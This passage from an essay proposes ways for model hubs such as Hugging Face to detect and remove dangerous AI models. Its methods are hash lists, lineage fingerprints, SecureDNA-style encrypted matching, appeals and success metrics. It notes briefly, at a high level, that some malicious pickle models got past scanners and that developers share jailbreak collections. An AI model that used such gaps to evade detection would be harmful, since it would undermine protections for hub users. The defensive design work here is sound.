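| Pickle scan | functions that a pickle file imports | code that could run on loading |
| Secrets scan | contents of files | passwords and access keys left in by mistake |
| Protect AI and JFrog | code inside model files | malicious behaviour |
| VirusTotal | hash of the file | files that antivirus programs have already flagged |

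Hugging Face already looks up its files' hashes in an outside database, VirusTotal, and checking a model list would be similar. But the VirusTotal lookup happens after publication, and a hub should check the model list before anyone can download the file.

### What the scanners find and miss

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company has scanned 4 million models since its partnership with Hugging Face began in October 2024. For comparison, the hub had more than 3 million models in September 2026.

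False alarms seem to have been common. JFrog claims that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on the hub. The scanner also found 25 malicious models that none of the others had flagged, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*. Both figures come from a company promoting its own product, and neither measures the share of malicious models that the scanners catch together.

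At least two malicious models got past the pickle scanner, probably because of how they were compressed. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found them and that Hugging Face removed them quickly once it knew. The scanner also had trouble with damaged files. A model list would face the same problem, because a hub can't hash the arrays of a file it can't read. The hub should record such a file as unchecked and keep it offline until the check succeeds.

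Scanners may also miss large files. In *ClamAV*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user says ClamAV can't scan files over 2 GB and asks how the company scans them. Hugging Face may have a way around this limit, and Cisco's version may not have the limit. Many weight files are bigger than 2 GB, though, so a hub should still test its scanner on a file that large before relying on it.

### Why a dangerous model passes

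Except for the secrets scan, all of these checks protect the person who downloads a file by looking for code that would attack their computer. A model tuned to write malware can pass them because it contains only numbers and no malware, and its file can be as well formed as any other model's.

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that the company checks for malicious code. The list omits Safetensors, which makes sense because the format was designed to hold no code.

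Arc en Ciel, a smaller site for image models, has a stricter system than Hugging Face because it blocks every download until the file has passed a scan. In October 2026 all 16,064 of its downloadable files had passed, and 15,976 of them were safetensors files, according to Arc en Ciel's *Model Safety & Download Verification* (2026). These results show that the files are safe to open, but not what pictures the models can make.

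Hugging Face shows a warning when a scan finds an unsafe file and advises the owner to remove it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) criticises this approach because a small tag gives users little protection. Tagging a dangerous model could also do harm, because while people usually want to avoid malware, a tag on a model that makes abuse images would help people looking for one to find it.

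ClamAV accepts lists of file hashes, so a hub that already scans uploads with it could load the model list into it. The hub would also need to handle matches with that list separately, holding the file back and alerting only its own staff. Otherwise, each match would produce a public warning and leave the file available.

### Where each new check belongs

A hub should run the cheapest and most reliable checks first:

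1. **Before the upload**, compare the SHA-256 hash from the uploader's program with the list.
2. **Before publication**, compute the SHA-256 hash again from the stored file, along with the hashes of its arrays and its standard form.
3. **In a queue**, compute a lineage fingerprint and compare it with the listed models. Image adapters can go through a classifier at this point.
4. **Last**, have a person review the uploads that the earlier checks could not settle.

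Hugging Face's software already computes every file's SHA-256 hash before it sends the file to a repository, as XciD (2026) explains in *feat*, a proposed code change. This makes the first check possible. If the hash is on the list, the hub can refuse the file without receiving it.

The hub can't rely on the uploader's SHA-256 hash alone, because it comes from the uploader's computer and anyone can modify the upload program. The *Upload Protocol* includes a test that the uploader has the file's chunks, but doesn't mention a similar test for the hash. Hugging Face may verify the hash anyway. A hub that doesn't should compute its own before publishing the file.

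The hub may have to read an uploaded file back from storage to hash it. When someone uploads a copy of a model that is already on the hub, the upload program sends few or no chunks, so the hub can't hash the whole file as it arrives.

Chunk hashes offer another early check on this system. The recipe in step 4 of the upload covers every chunk, so the hub could compare all the chunk hashes with the listed ones without reading the weights. A 16 GB model has about 244,000 chunks, and their hashes take up 8 MB. This check would catch a file with edited metadata, for example, because nearly all of its chunks would still match. The lookups in step 2 cover too little of the file, because the program can query only the first chunk and about one in 1,024 of the others, according to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*.

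Fingerprint checks belong in a queue because they take longer and need more interpretation. A hub could publish most models before their checks finish, since holding every upload for days would annoy thousands of legitimate users. It could hold back only models with another warning sign, such as a partial match on arrays or an account that has uploaded a listed model before.

### How long the checks take

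XciD gives a SHA-256 speed of about 280–310 MB/s on a processor without special hardware for it. The table assumes 300 MB/s for hashing, 1 GB/s for loading a model onto GPUs and 2 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB.

| Check | 16 GB model | 1-trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an existing hash | under a second | under a second |
| Computing SHA-256 | 53 seconds | 1 hour 51 minutes |
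| Hashing the standard form | 1 minute 47 seconds | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Loading the model for an activation fingerprint | 16 seconds on one GPU | 33 minutes on at least 25 GPUs |

The standard form takes twice as long because it uses 4 bytes for every 2-byte number. The hub can compute the SHA-256 hash in the same pass, so it only has to read the file once.

These are slow cases. At the fastest speed Wang and colleagues measured for hashing whole files, the 2 TB model would take about five minutes instead of almost two hours. A hub can also hash the model's separate files at the same time. With 32 of the slower processors, even the standard form would take about seven minutes if storage could supply the data fast enough.

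Once a model is loaded onto the GPUs, running the 200 questions for a fingerprint like REEF takes only seconds. Loading the largest model would occupy 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each for 33 minutes. That is about 14 GPU-hours, which costs $42 at $3 per GPU-hour. Few people publish models of this size, so the total cost would be small.

The daily workload is also manageable. Lan and colleagues counted 2.75 million model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026, and the figure had passed 3 million by September, an increase of at least 1,400 a day. If each new repository held a 16 GB model, a single slow processor could compute each day's SHA-256 hashes in about 21 hours. Fingerprinting the models, at one GPU-minute each, would take 23 GPU-hours and cost about $70 a day. Updates to existing repositories would add to this, but the computing would still cost much less than the staff who review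 the matches.

### Private, encrypted and split files

Only the owner and people with permission can open a private repository. A gated repository has a public page, but users have to request access to the files. The hub stores the files in both cases, so it can run the same checks on them as on files in public repositories.

Hugging Face's arrangements with Cisco and VirusTotal cover public files. Checking only public files against the model list would miss listed models shared through private repositories with many members. The hub should treat gated files as public, because strangers can obtain them. For private files, it could run the exact hash check at upload, which reveals nothing about a file that isn't listed, and delay the fingerprint check until the owner publishes the repository or shares it with other people. It should check again when a private repository becomes public, since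 the list may have grown since the upload.

Files in Storage Buckets may have no SHA-256 hash, so the hub would have to compute one or use the chunk hashes. Checks should also cover dataset repositories and Spaces, because an uploader can put a weight file in any of them. Bitdefender found the Android malware in a dataset repository.

Encryption defeats every check on the weights, so a hub can recognise only an exact copy of the encrypted file, as with packed malware. Public model repositories have little legitimate need for encrypted weights, so a hub could refuse them there. It can allow them unchecked in private storage, where companies may have good reasons to encrypt their models.

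Split files are easier to handle. The hub should wait until all parts of a model have arrived and then combine their headers to see which arrays the model contains. If some parts are missing, it can still compare the arrays it has, but it can't compute a hash for the whole model.

### Checking old files again

Civitai's daily recheck for exact copies would also be practical on a much larger hub if the hub kept the hash of every upload. Wang and colleagues counted 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face, and the SHA-256 hashes of that many files would take up only 182 MB.

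It is less clear how thoroughly Hugging Face rechecks old files for malware. An older version of Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* lists both commits and visits to the repository page as triggers for a scan, but the current version lists only commits. VirusTotal lookups still happen on each visit, and JFrog scans public models every few hours. For a hash list of dangerous models, a new entry should trigger the recheck, because if the recheck waited for a visit, the visitor might download the model before it finished.

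Adding a new type of hash takes more work because the hub has to read every stored file once. Hugging Face's *repositories storage* gives a total of 45 PB for models, datasets and Spaces at the time of writing. At 300 MB/s per processor, hashing all of it would take about 42,000 processor-hours, or less than two days on 1,000 processors. This would cost about $2,100 at an assumed 5 cents per processor-hour. The hub could hash less data by skipping datasets that contain no weight files.

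Fingerprinting the whole collection would cost more. At one GPU-minute for each of 3 million models, it would take 50,000 GPU-hours and cost about $150,000. If the hub saved the results, it would have to do this only once, and it could then compare each new entry with the saved tables. REEF's table of 40,000 numbers takes up about 160 KB per model, or 480 GB for all 3 million. The hub could start with the most downloaded models, since a copy that nobody downloads does little harm.

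### Which companies can see the file

A company can match a model only if it has the file in a readable form. The table shows what different companies normally see.

| Company | What it sees | Possible matches | What else it can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | files, descriptions and accounts | all types | repository, account |
| Inference host | weights that it runs for customers | all types | customer account |
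| Cloud storage provider | files as the customer stores them | all types, if the files are whole and unencrypted | customer account |
| Content delivery network | requests and temporary copies | occasionally an exact hash | web address, customer account |
| Payment company | customer, seller and amount | none | customer or seller account |

An inference host runs models on its own servers and lets customers use them over the internet. It has to load the weights, so it can apply the same checks as a hub. This could catch a listed model when someone gets it elsewhere, such as from a forum, and turns to a host because they lack the hardware to run it.

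Cloud storage providers can read many of their customers' files but may not be able to recognise them. Hugging Face keeps its data in remote storage such as Amazon S3, according to Hugging Face's *Xet*. Under its older system, each stored object was a complete file named by its hash. The newer system stores bundles of compressed chunks, which may come from several files. Amazon could hash a bundle, but the result wouldn't match the SHA-256 hash of any weight file. Hugging Face has the instructions for rebuilding the files, so it is in a much better position to check them.

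A content delivery network, which keeps temporary copies of popular files on servers close to users, has a similar problem when downloads arrive in pieces. IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft technical standard for Hugging Face's system, includes queries that a download program uses to find out how to rebuild a file. The program then fetches the pieces and puts them together on the user's computer, so the network may never have the whole file. With some services, the network also passes on encrypted traffic that it cannot read. It can still block a web address that a hub or the police have identified.

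Payment companies can't match files, so giving them hashes would be pointless. They may be able to stop payments to a site that sells dangerous models, but they need the seller's name and evidence from someone who has seen what the site sells.

Hubs are therefore the most important place for the check, and the largest, Hugging Face, may soon have a new owner. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to other companies' models and chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the US Justice Department has since asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for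 Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia says it can help improve the hub's safety and model testing, which might make the more expensive checks easier to fund. But Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models there, so it would control a hub that decides whether to block its competitors' models. A list operator negotiating with Hugging Face now should ask for a written agreement that would stay in force after the sale and that leaves decisions about new entries to independent assessors.

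## Sharing the list, acting on matches and measuring results

An agreement with Hugging Face or any other hub needs an organisation to keep the list, share it and correct its mistakes. A child-safety charity, an industry body, a government institute or the hubs themselves could do this.

### Who should run the list

A charity is the natural host for a list of models built to make CSAM. Thorn already keeps such a list, and NCMEC has software for sharing one. The manual for NCMEC's hash-sharing system describes separate databases for different members and kinds of material, including AI-generated CSAM. Some members can only read entries, while others can also add them. The system accepts only images and videos, so NCMEC would have to create a new type of entry for weight files. A US court has treated NCMEC as a government body, so hubs should stay free to decide whether to use the list.

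The first host doesn't have to be permanent. Thorn led the creation of an industry platform for sharing CSAM hashes in 2012, and the platform moved to NCMEC in 2014. One member may also come to supply most of a shared list. In an undated interview published by Google, a speaker from NCMEC describes Google as the platform's largest contributor, with about 74% of the hashes. This matters little for CSAM, because the law defines what belongs on the list. But if one developer supplied three quarters of a list of lawful models, the list would reflect that developer's priorities.

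The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI developers support. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's June testimony to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). All six signed [a voluntary agreement to share information](#) in March 2025.

 According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three subjects:

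- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and other security information, under arrangements meant to protect confidentiality and comply with antitrust law. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that these companies also use the Forum to share information about distillation attempts. None of these descriptions mentions hashes of weight files. The hash of a stolen model might count as information about a threat, but the hash of a CSAM adapter for an ordinary image generator doesn't fit any of the three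 subjects well.

The Forum's membership is a bigger problem. Hugging Face and Civitai don't belong to it, and its planned pilot with outsiders will start with other frontier AI companies. Its members also sell models that compete with the free ones on hubs, so their decisions would look self-interested even when right. The Forum could still pass on evidence and the hashes of its members' leaked models. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for such sharing.

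Government institutes can test models and distribute warnings. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), for example, has a label that lets recipients share it without restriction. But a government list would raise the search and censorship problems described earlier, and hubs abroad might distrust it. The hubs have the most evidence and can act on it, but they would be judging models from companies they do business with or compete against.

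Two lists would probably work best. A child-safety charity would keep the one for CSAM models, and a small independent non-profit would keep the other. The hubs would fund the non-profit, developers and governments would give it evidence, and its assessors would work for none of them.

### What a leaked list would reveal

Someone with a leaked list could find the models by looking for the same hashes on a hub. Nobody can turn a SHA-256 hash back into a weight file, but hubs publish the hashes of files that anyone can download. For example, Hugging Face's *testing-malicious-models / example_model.safetensors*, an ordinary file page, displays the file's SHA-256 hash.

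Civitai's *Model versions* describes a public service that takes up to 10,000 SHA-256 hashes per request and returns the identifier of each matching model. A list of 1,000 models with a few files each would fit into a single request.

Hugging Face had no public search by hash in June 2025, according to a reply by Triskel Data Deterministic AI in the company's forum thread *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*. However, a program can request file details from one repository at a time, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. At an assumed 10 requests a second, covering 3 million repositories would take about three and a half days.

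A leak would do the most harm before hubs have removed the models, or where a hub doesn't use the list. A removed model may also leave a record. Civitai's service returns nothing for an unpublished version, but it can mark a moderated model as "Archived" or "TakenDown". If that record still includes the model's name, a searcher can use it to look for copies elsewhere, so hubs should return nothing for a listed model.

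### Ways to share the list

The simplest method is to give every member the full list. Hubs can then check uploads on their own computers, even if the operator's server fails, and the operator learns nothing about their users. But one careless member can leak the full list.

A central server stores the list. Each hub sends the hash of an upload, and the server returns any matching entry. The server's operator therefore learns which files the hub is checking. This hardly matters for public files, but it could reveal that a company has a particular model in a private repository.

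Encrypted matching hides the hub's query from the operator and the list from the hub. SecureDNA uses this method to screen orders for custom DNA.

| Method | Who could leak the readable list | What the operator learns | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list for members | operator or any member | nothing about uploads | all |
| Central server | operator | every hash or fingerprint it receives | all |
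| Encrypted matching | whoever compiles the list | number of queries and which entries match | exact hashes, including those of arrays and standard forms |

### How SecureDNA works

SecureDNA is a free service for companies that make DNA to order. It compares their orders with a list of hazards, such as viruses that could cause a pandemic. The orders may contain trade secrets, and the list could help someone choose a dangerous virus or avoid detection, so both need protection. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe the process:

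1. A program on the company's computer cuts the ordered sequence into short, overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number, a step called blinding, and sends the result to separate computers called keyservers.
3. The keyservers apply a secret key to the blinded piece, which they can't read.
4. The company's program removes the blinding. This leaves a keyed hash, a code that nobody can compute without the keyservers' help.
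5. The program sends the keyed hash to a database server, which compares it with the keyed hashes of the listed pieces.
6. The server answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and adds a signed, dated record of the list version it used.

Here is a simplified version with small numbers, in which the piece of DNA is the number 2:

```
company blinds the piece with its secret, 3     2³ = 8     sends 8
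keyserver applies its secret, 2                 8² = 64    returns 64
company removes the blinding                    ∛64 = 4    sends 4
database entry for the same piece               2² = 4     match
```

The keyserver receives only 8 and the database receives only 4. In this toy version, the company could easily work out the keyserver's secret from 8 and 64. Real systems use arithmetic that makes this infeasible.

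SecureDNA also splits the key between several keyservers. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five can process a request, so two can be offline. To steal the key, an intruder would have to break into three keyservers between two key changes.

The key is necessary because anyone who stole a list made with an ordinary hash function could hash every possible short piece of DNA and compare the results with the list. Nobody can guess a whole weight file this way, but hubs already publish the hashes of millions of files, which a thief could compare with a stolen list. A keyed list would prevent this direct comparison.

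This method finds only exact matches, so SecureDNA computes likely variants of some hazards in advance. It also removes pieces that occur in harmless organisms. A model list can likewise add converted copies of dangerous models and remove arrays that harmless models share. Lineage fingerprints have to be compared by how close they are, so hubs would have to send them to the operator or compare them locally.

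Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the prototype used about $8,000 of computing a year. In a test on 67 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) from real orders, the prototype denied 0.41% of genes. Baum and colleagues found no random false alarms, but many of the denied genes came from relatives of the hazard they matched.

### Whether a model list needs encryption

SecureDNA limits how many queries each company can make, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by trying one sequence after another. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around the limits. The servers couldn't verify who was contacting them, so an attacker who tricked an honest company into connecting to a malicious server could pose as that company. Version 1.1.0 fixed this. SecureDNA's team also told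 the researchers that it relied partly on monitoring for unusual behaviour.

Rate limits would be harder to set for models. A hub with 5.7 million files would want to check all of them when it joined, and a thief trying to decode the list would make the same 5.7 million queries. The operator could supervise one full check and then allow, for example, 20,000 queries a day. Someone who stole the hub's account would need about nine months to repeat that check.

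The two systems also have different secrets to protect. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that hiding the list was not very important, partly because most known hazards are already public. The team seemed to care most about keeping orders private. For a model list, the priorities are nearly the opposite, because most uploads are public and the list is sensitive.

For public files, I would therefore have each hub send its hashes to the operator, which compares them with the list. The operator can keep these hashes and check them again whenever it adds an entry. The full list stays on the operator's server, and a hub receives an entry and the reasons for it only after a match. Encrypted matching is worth adding for private files, but it can't hide the entries from the operator, which has to explain them and hear appeals.

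### What to do about a match

A hub has five main responses, and the evidence should determine which it uses:

- **Hold for review:** pause downloads for a short, fixed time while a person examines the file.
- **Restrict access:** let only the owner and approved people open the file.
- **Remove:** refuse the upload or take the file down.
- **Suspend the account:** stop the user from uploading anything else.
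- **Tell other members:** send them the confirmed result and any new hashes.

| Match | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | remove automatically | a person reviews it if the uploader appeals |
| Standard form | restrict to the owner | a person confirms the match within one working day, then removes the file |
| Fingerprint | hold for up to three working days | remove a close copy, test a model with further training, release the rest |

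Automatic removal is reasonable for an exact match because the chance of an accidental match is negligible and assessors have already examined the file. A standard-form match is almost as strong, but a fault in the program that translates array names could cause a false match. A fingerprint match shows only that two models are related. If reviewers don't reach a decision within three days, the hub should release the file, so that a shortage of reviewers doesn't keep it blocked indefinitely. A hub could leave older models up during the review unless the match is very close, because a first scan may flag hundreds at once.

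Restricted access also suits researchers with a good reason to use a listed model. In SecureDNA's similar system, a biosafety officer signs an exemption for a particular hazard and laboratory. Each time somebody uses the exemption, the system notifies the laboratory's head, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. A university could approve researchers similarly, although an exemption would not make an illegal model legal to possess.

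A match alone should not lead to suspension, because people often upload copies of models without knowing much about them. A second upload after a clear warning is better evidence, and so is a description that shows the user knew what the model was for.

Only the staff who need matches should see them. Coop, an open-source review tool from ROOST, limits its queue of suspected CSAM to three staff roles. When a hub confirms an altered copy, it should send the operator the new hashes and include the user's name only if the law requires or clearly permits it. Other hubs can then report what they did. On Meta's ThreatExchange, a system for sharing threat data, members can mark an entry as under review, reviewed or absent from their platform, according to Meta's *React to/Give feedback on existing signals*.

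### Notice, appeals and corrections

The hub should notify the uploader on the day it acts, unless the police have lawfully asked it to wait. The notice should name the kind of match and include the statement of reasons that EU law requires, even for uploaders outside the EU.

An uploader may appeal by disputing the match or the model's place on the list. The hub can decide whether two files match, and five working days should be enough. If the uploader argues that the listed model is harmless, the hub should forward the appeal to the operator. An assessor who didn't make the original decision should then answer within ten more working days. If the match is exact, the file stays down during the appeal.

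The operator needs the power to correct its own list, because an uploader shouldn't have to find out which hub or developer proposed a mistaken entry. According to its *False Positive Contacts*, Google Threat Intelligence can't change the verdicts it collects from many security companies, so the owner of a wrongly flagged file has to contact the company responsible.

NCMEC's system has useful features for correcting entries. A member can give positive or negative feedback on another member's entry, with reasons for negative feedback. A contributor can withdraw an entry, and other members see the deletion the next time they request changes. Each reply to such a request gives the time of the latest change, and the member starts its next request from that time so it doesn't miss any.

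Deleting an entry doesn't restore a model that hubs have already removed. After a mistake, the following should happen:

1. The operator withdraws the entry with all its hashes and fingerprints, and tells every hub that had a match.
2. Each hub restores the file within one working day, lifts any penalty based on the match and notifies the uploader.
3. Each hub confirms to the operator that it has finished.
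4. The operator publishes the cause of the mistake and checks other entries that rely on the same evidence.

Hubs can restore a file only if they still have it, so they should keep offline copies of the lawful models they remove for at least six months. The matching software should enforce the expiry dates of entries for general models, so that an entry lapses automatically if the operator misses a review. Entries for illegal models can stay until the law changes or someone shows that the entry is wrong.

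### Measures that can show failure

The number of blocked uploads is easy to report but is a weak measure of success. USP's *Mask ball*, a blog post on a university site, objects that such counts mix files uploaded before their hashes were added to the list with attempts made afterwards. A hub should at least report the two separately. Four other measures would be more useful, because their bad results would be hard to mistake for good ones.

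**Test copies.** The operator trains a harmless model, lists it as a test entry and, with the agreement of a few senior people at the hub, uploads copies through ordinary accounts. These should include an unchanged copy, one with new metadata, a quantized one and one with further training. The operator should also upload harmless relatives to measure false flags. Even if the hub catches all 20 copies of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind could be as high as about 15%, so the tests need repeating.

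DNA screening offers a precedent. SecureDNA's developers tested their screening system on sequences lightly altered to disguise them. EBRC (2025), a response to a US executive order, recommends that outside organisations assess DNA companies' screening using test data from NIST. Outside testers would also be better for a model list, because its operator may choose alterations it knows its own methods can detect.

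**Time until a removed model reappears.** People outside the hubs should search for copies on a fixed schedule, including on sites that don't use the list. If the list works, the median time should grow. Their search methods must stay at least as good, because a weaker search would also make the time look longer.

Hubs should report the **share of flags overturned** separately for each kind of match. Appeals will miss some errors because many people won't bother to appeal, so a second reviewer should also check a random sample of the other flags. If more than 1% of exact matches turn out to be wrong, the operator should stop adding entries to the list until it finds the cause.

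**Downloads before removal.** Civitai's public records include a download count for each model version, and Hugging Face records total downloads for each repository. Hubs should add up the downloads of every copy they remove, because one copy with 10,000 downloads matters more than ten copies with five each.

The operator should also track how much of the market uses the list. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial DNA providers would need to screen their orders to reduce risk meaningfully. Models may need higher coverage, because a single hub outside the scheme can supply the same file to everyone, whereas a DNA company has to make each order.

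### When more blocked uploads mean nothing

Here are invented results for ten listed models in January, with two possible outcomes for June. The searcher in the last row spends half an hour looking for each model.

```

January    June, A    June, B
uploads blocked                           100        400         40
altered copies that got through            20         20          2
share of uploads stopped                  83%        95%        95%
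downloads of listed models and copies   3,000      3,000        500
models a searcher can find            8 of 10    8 of 10    3 of 10
```

In outcome A, blocked uploads quadrupled because one person used a program to submit the same file 300 times. The share of uploads blocked also rose, from 83% to 95%. But just as many altered copies got through as before, and the models are still just as easy to find.

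In outcome B, the hub has started to catch altered copies and many uploaders have given up. The hub blocks fewer uploads than in January, but downloads have fallen by five sixths. The share of uploads stopped is 95% in both outcomes, so only the last two rows show whether people can still get the models.

An operator should decide before launch what it will do if its results look like outcome A after a year. It could work on recognising altered copies or try to persuade more hubs to join. Adding exact hashes would probably raise only the number in the first row.
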